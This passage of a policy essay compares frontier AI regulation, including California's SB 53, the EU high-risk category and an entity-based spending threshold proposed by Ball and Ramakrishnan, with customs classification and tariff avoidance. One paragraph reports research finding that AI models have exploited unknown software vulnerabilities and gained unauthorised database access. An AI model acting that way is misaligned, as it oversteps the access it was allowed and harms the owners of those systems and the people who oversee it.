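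The "trust" side is harder to check than a customs form, where an importer fills in a code, a value and a country, and an officer can say whether each is right. SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted, so a company can publish a vague safety framework that is hard to prove false.

California may add to this. On 18 November 2026 the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

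### Goods and models

Customs officers can hold a shipment until the importer pays or posts a bond. Nobody has a similar power to hold a trained model before it reaches its first user, and a developer can use a powerful model internally without releasing it. An officer can open a crate and see that it contains pullovers, but inspecting a finished model does not reveal how much compute was used to train it.

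However, customs officers open few crates. Much of their evidence comes from documents that the importer, carrier and exporter produce separately, which makes a false document easier to catch. Cloud companies' records could provide a similar check for AI, but the state laws do not require them, so this difference comes partly from the nature of models and partly from a choice by legislators.

Customs offices also issue thousands of rulings a year, which give importers precedents for most ordinary goods, and one bad ruling seldom matters much. The top tier of the proposed FRONTIER Act would cover roughly five companies, so one wrong decision could exempt a fifth of them. Five companies are also much easier to watch than hundreds of thousands of importers. The difference in the number of cases nearly disappears when the law defines AI systems by their use. The appliedAI Institute found 142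 high-risk companies among German start-ups alone, and an authority dealing with firms like these will soon have a caseload rather like a customs office's.

A more serious objection is that customs cases can run for seven years because the delay does little harm. The importer has its goods, the government has its money or a bond, and the loser pays what it owes with interest. American officers normally don't fix the final duty until about 314 days after the goods arrive. But Ziosi and colleagues report that AI models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to databases. A refund can't undo that kind of harm, so a law meant to prevent it has to settle who is covered before anything goes wrong. Customs procedures are a poor model for such a law, although the customs record is still useful for predicting what firms will do.

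Critics can also point out that tariff rates vary by degree, while AI obligations often come as a package. Congress could make redesign less rewarding by setting sugar duties on a sliding scale, but a requirement to publish a safety framework can't be scaled the same way. This contrast is easy to overstate, because the tariff also has sharp jumps, such as the one from 2.5 to 25 percent that made rear seats worth fitting, and the state AI laws have two tiers, with heavier obligations for companies above the revenue limit.

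The cost of falling on one side of a legal boundary matters more than how the boundary is drawn. An importer owes duty on every unit, so the saving from a lower rate grows with sales. Much of the cost of complying with an AI law is fixed, since a safety framework costs about the same for a model with a million users as for one with a billion. A small firm therefore has proportionally more to gain than a large developer by staying outside the law's scope. If AI firms respond to these costs as importers respond to duties, the boundary of the EU's high-risk class will come under serious pressure before the compute thresholds do.

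The best argument for the comparison is that the incentives are the same. Importers choose their own codes, developers count their own operations, and providers write their own reasons for an exemption. In each case the product can change faster than the law, and a firm that narrowly escapes a category benefits as much as one that escapes it easily. None of this depends on the product being physical. Nvidia's redesigned chips for China support the argument, but chips are still goods that cross a border, and there is no public case yet of a developer adjusting its training compute to stay outside a category.

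### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should avoid much of this classification by regulating large developers as companies. They compare banks with drugs. American regulators approve drugs one by one, because a drug stays the same after it ships. They supervise many financial firms as institutions, because financial products change constantly and a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI models are more like financial products. (Ball, a policy analyst, later worked on technology policy at the White House and then joined OpenAI.)

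Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Companies at the frontier change more slowly than models do, so legislators would have to adjust this number less often than a compute threshold. Officials would also not need to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A covered company would regularly report any major new capability it had found in any of its models.

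The proposal also covers risks that do not belong to any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method badly, or run dozens of small models together as a powerful system, though each used too little compute to be covered on its own. Ball and Ramakrishnan also make a good point against capability tests. If finding a dangerous ability brings a model under the law, a developer has a reason not to look for it, and a spending test removes that reason.

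A company could try to escape regulation by dividing its research spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to treat related firms as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Anti-dumping law supports them. Commerce often sets a separate duty rate for each foreign producer, so a producer with a high rate has reason to shift production to an affiliate with a low one. If affiliated producers could easily do this, Commerce can treat them as one company with one rate. The remedy is workable, but officials had to write the rule and must still investigate who controls whom.

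The proposal still has a definition problem. The sample text counts spending on activity "intended to develop or train" broadly capable models, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of human-like reasoning. A company that also makes search engines, chips and advertising tools would have some freedom to decide which engineers work on what. Its accountants would then argue about purpose, as Ford's lawyers did about vans, although a company spending $20 billion could hardly argue that less than $1 billion of it counted.

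SB 53 is already a hybrid, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it, because its strictest obligations depend on both the company's revenue and the model's training compute. Requiring both conditions exempts small firms from those obligations, but a company with very high revenue could also release a very capable model trained with less compute and have no obligations for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the alternative of applying the law when either condition is met, which would cover that company.

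A spending test works badly for small developers, since a small firm might spend only a few million dollars distilling someone else's model. A customs service can tolerate missing small cheats because a handful of importers may account for most of the lost duty, as in Madagascar, but one small developer could release a model that helps people build weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread far beyond the leading companies and say they have no very good answer. They write that strict controls on who may possess such models might then be necessary, but that these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between governments.
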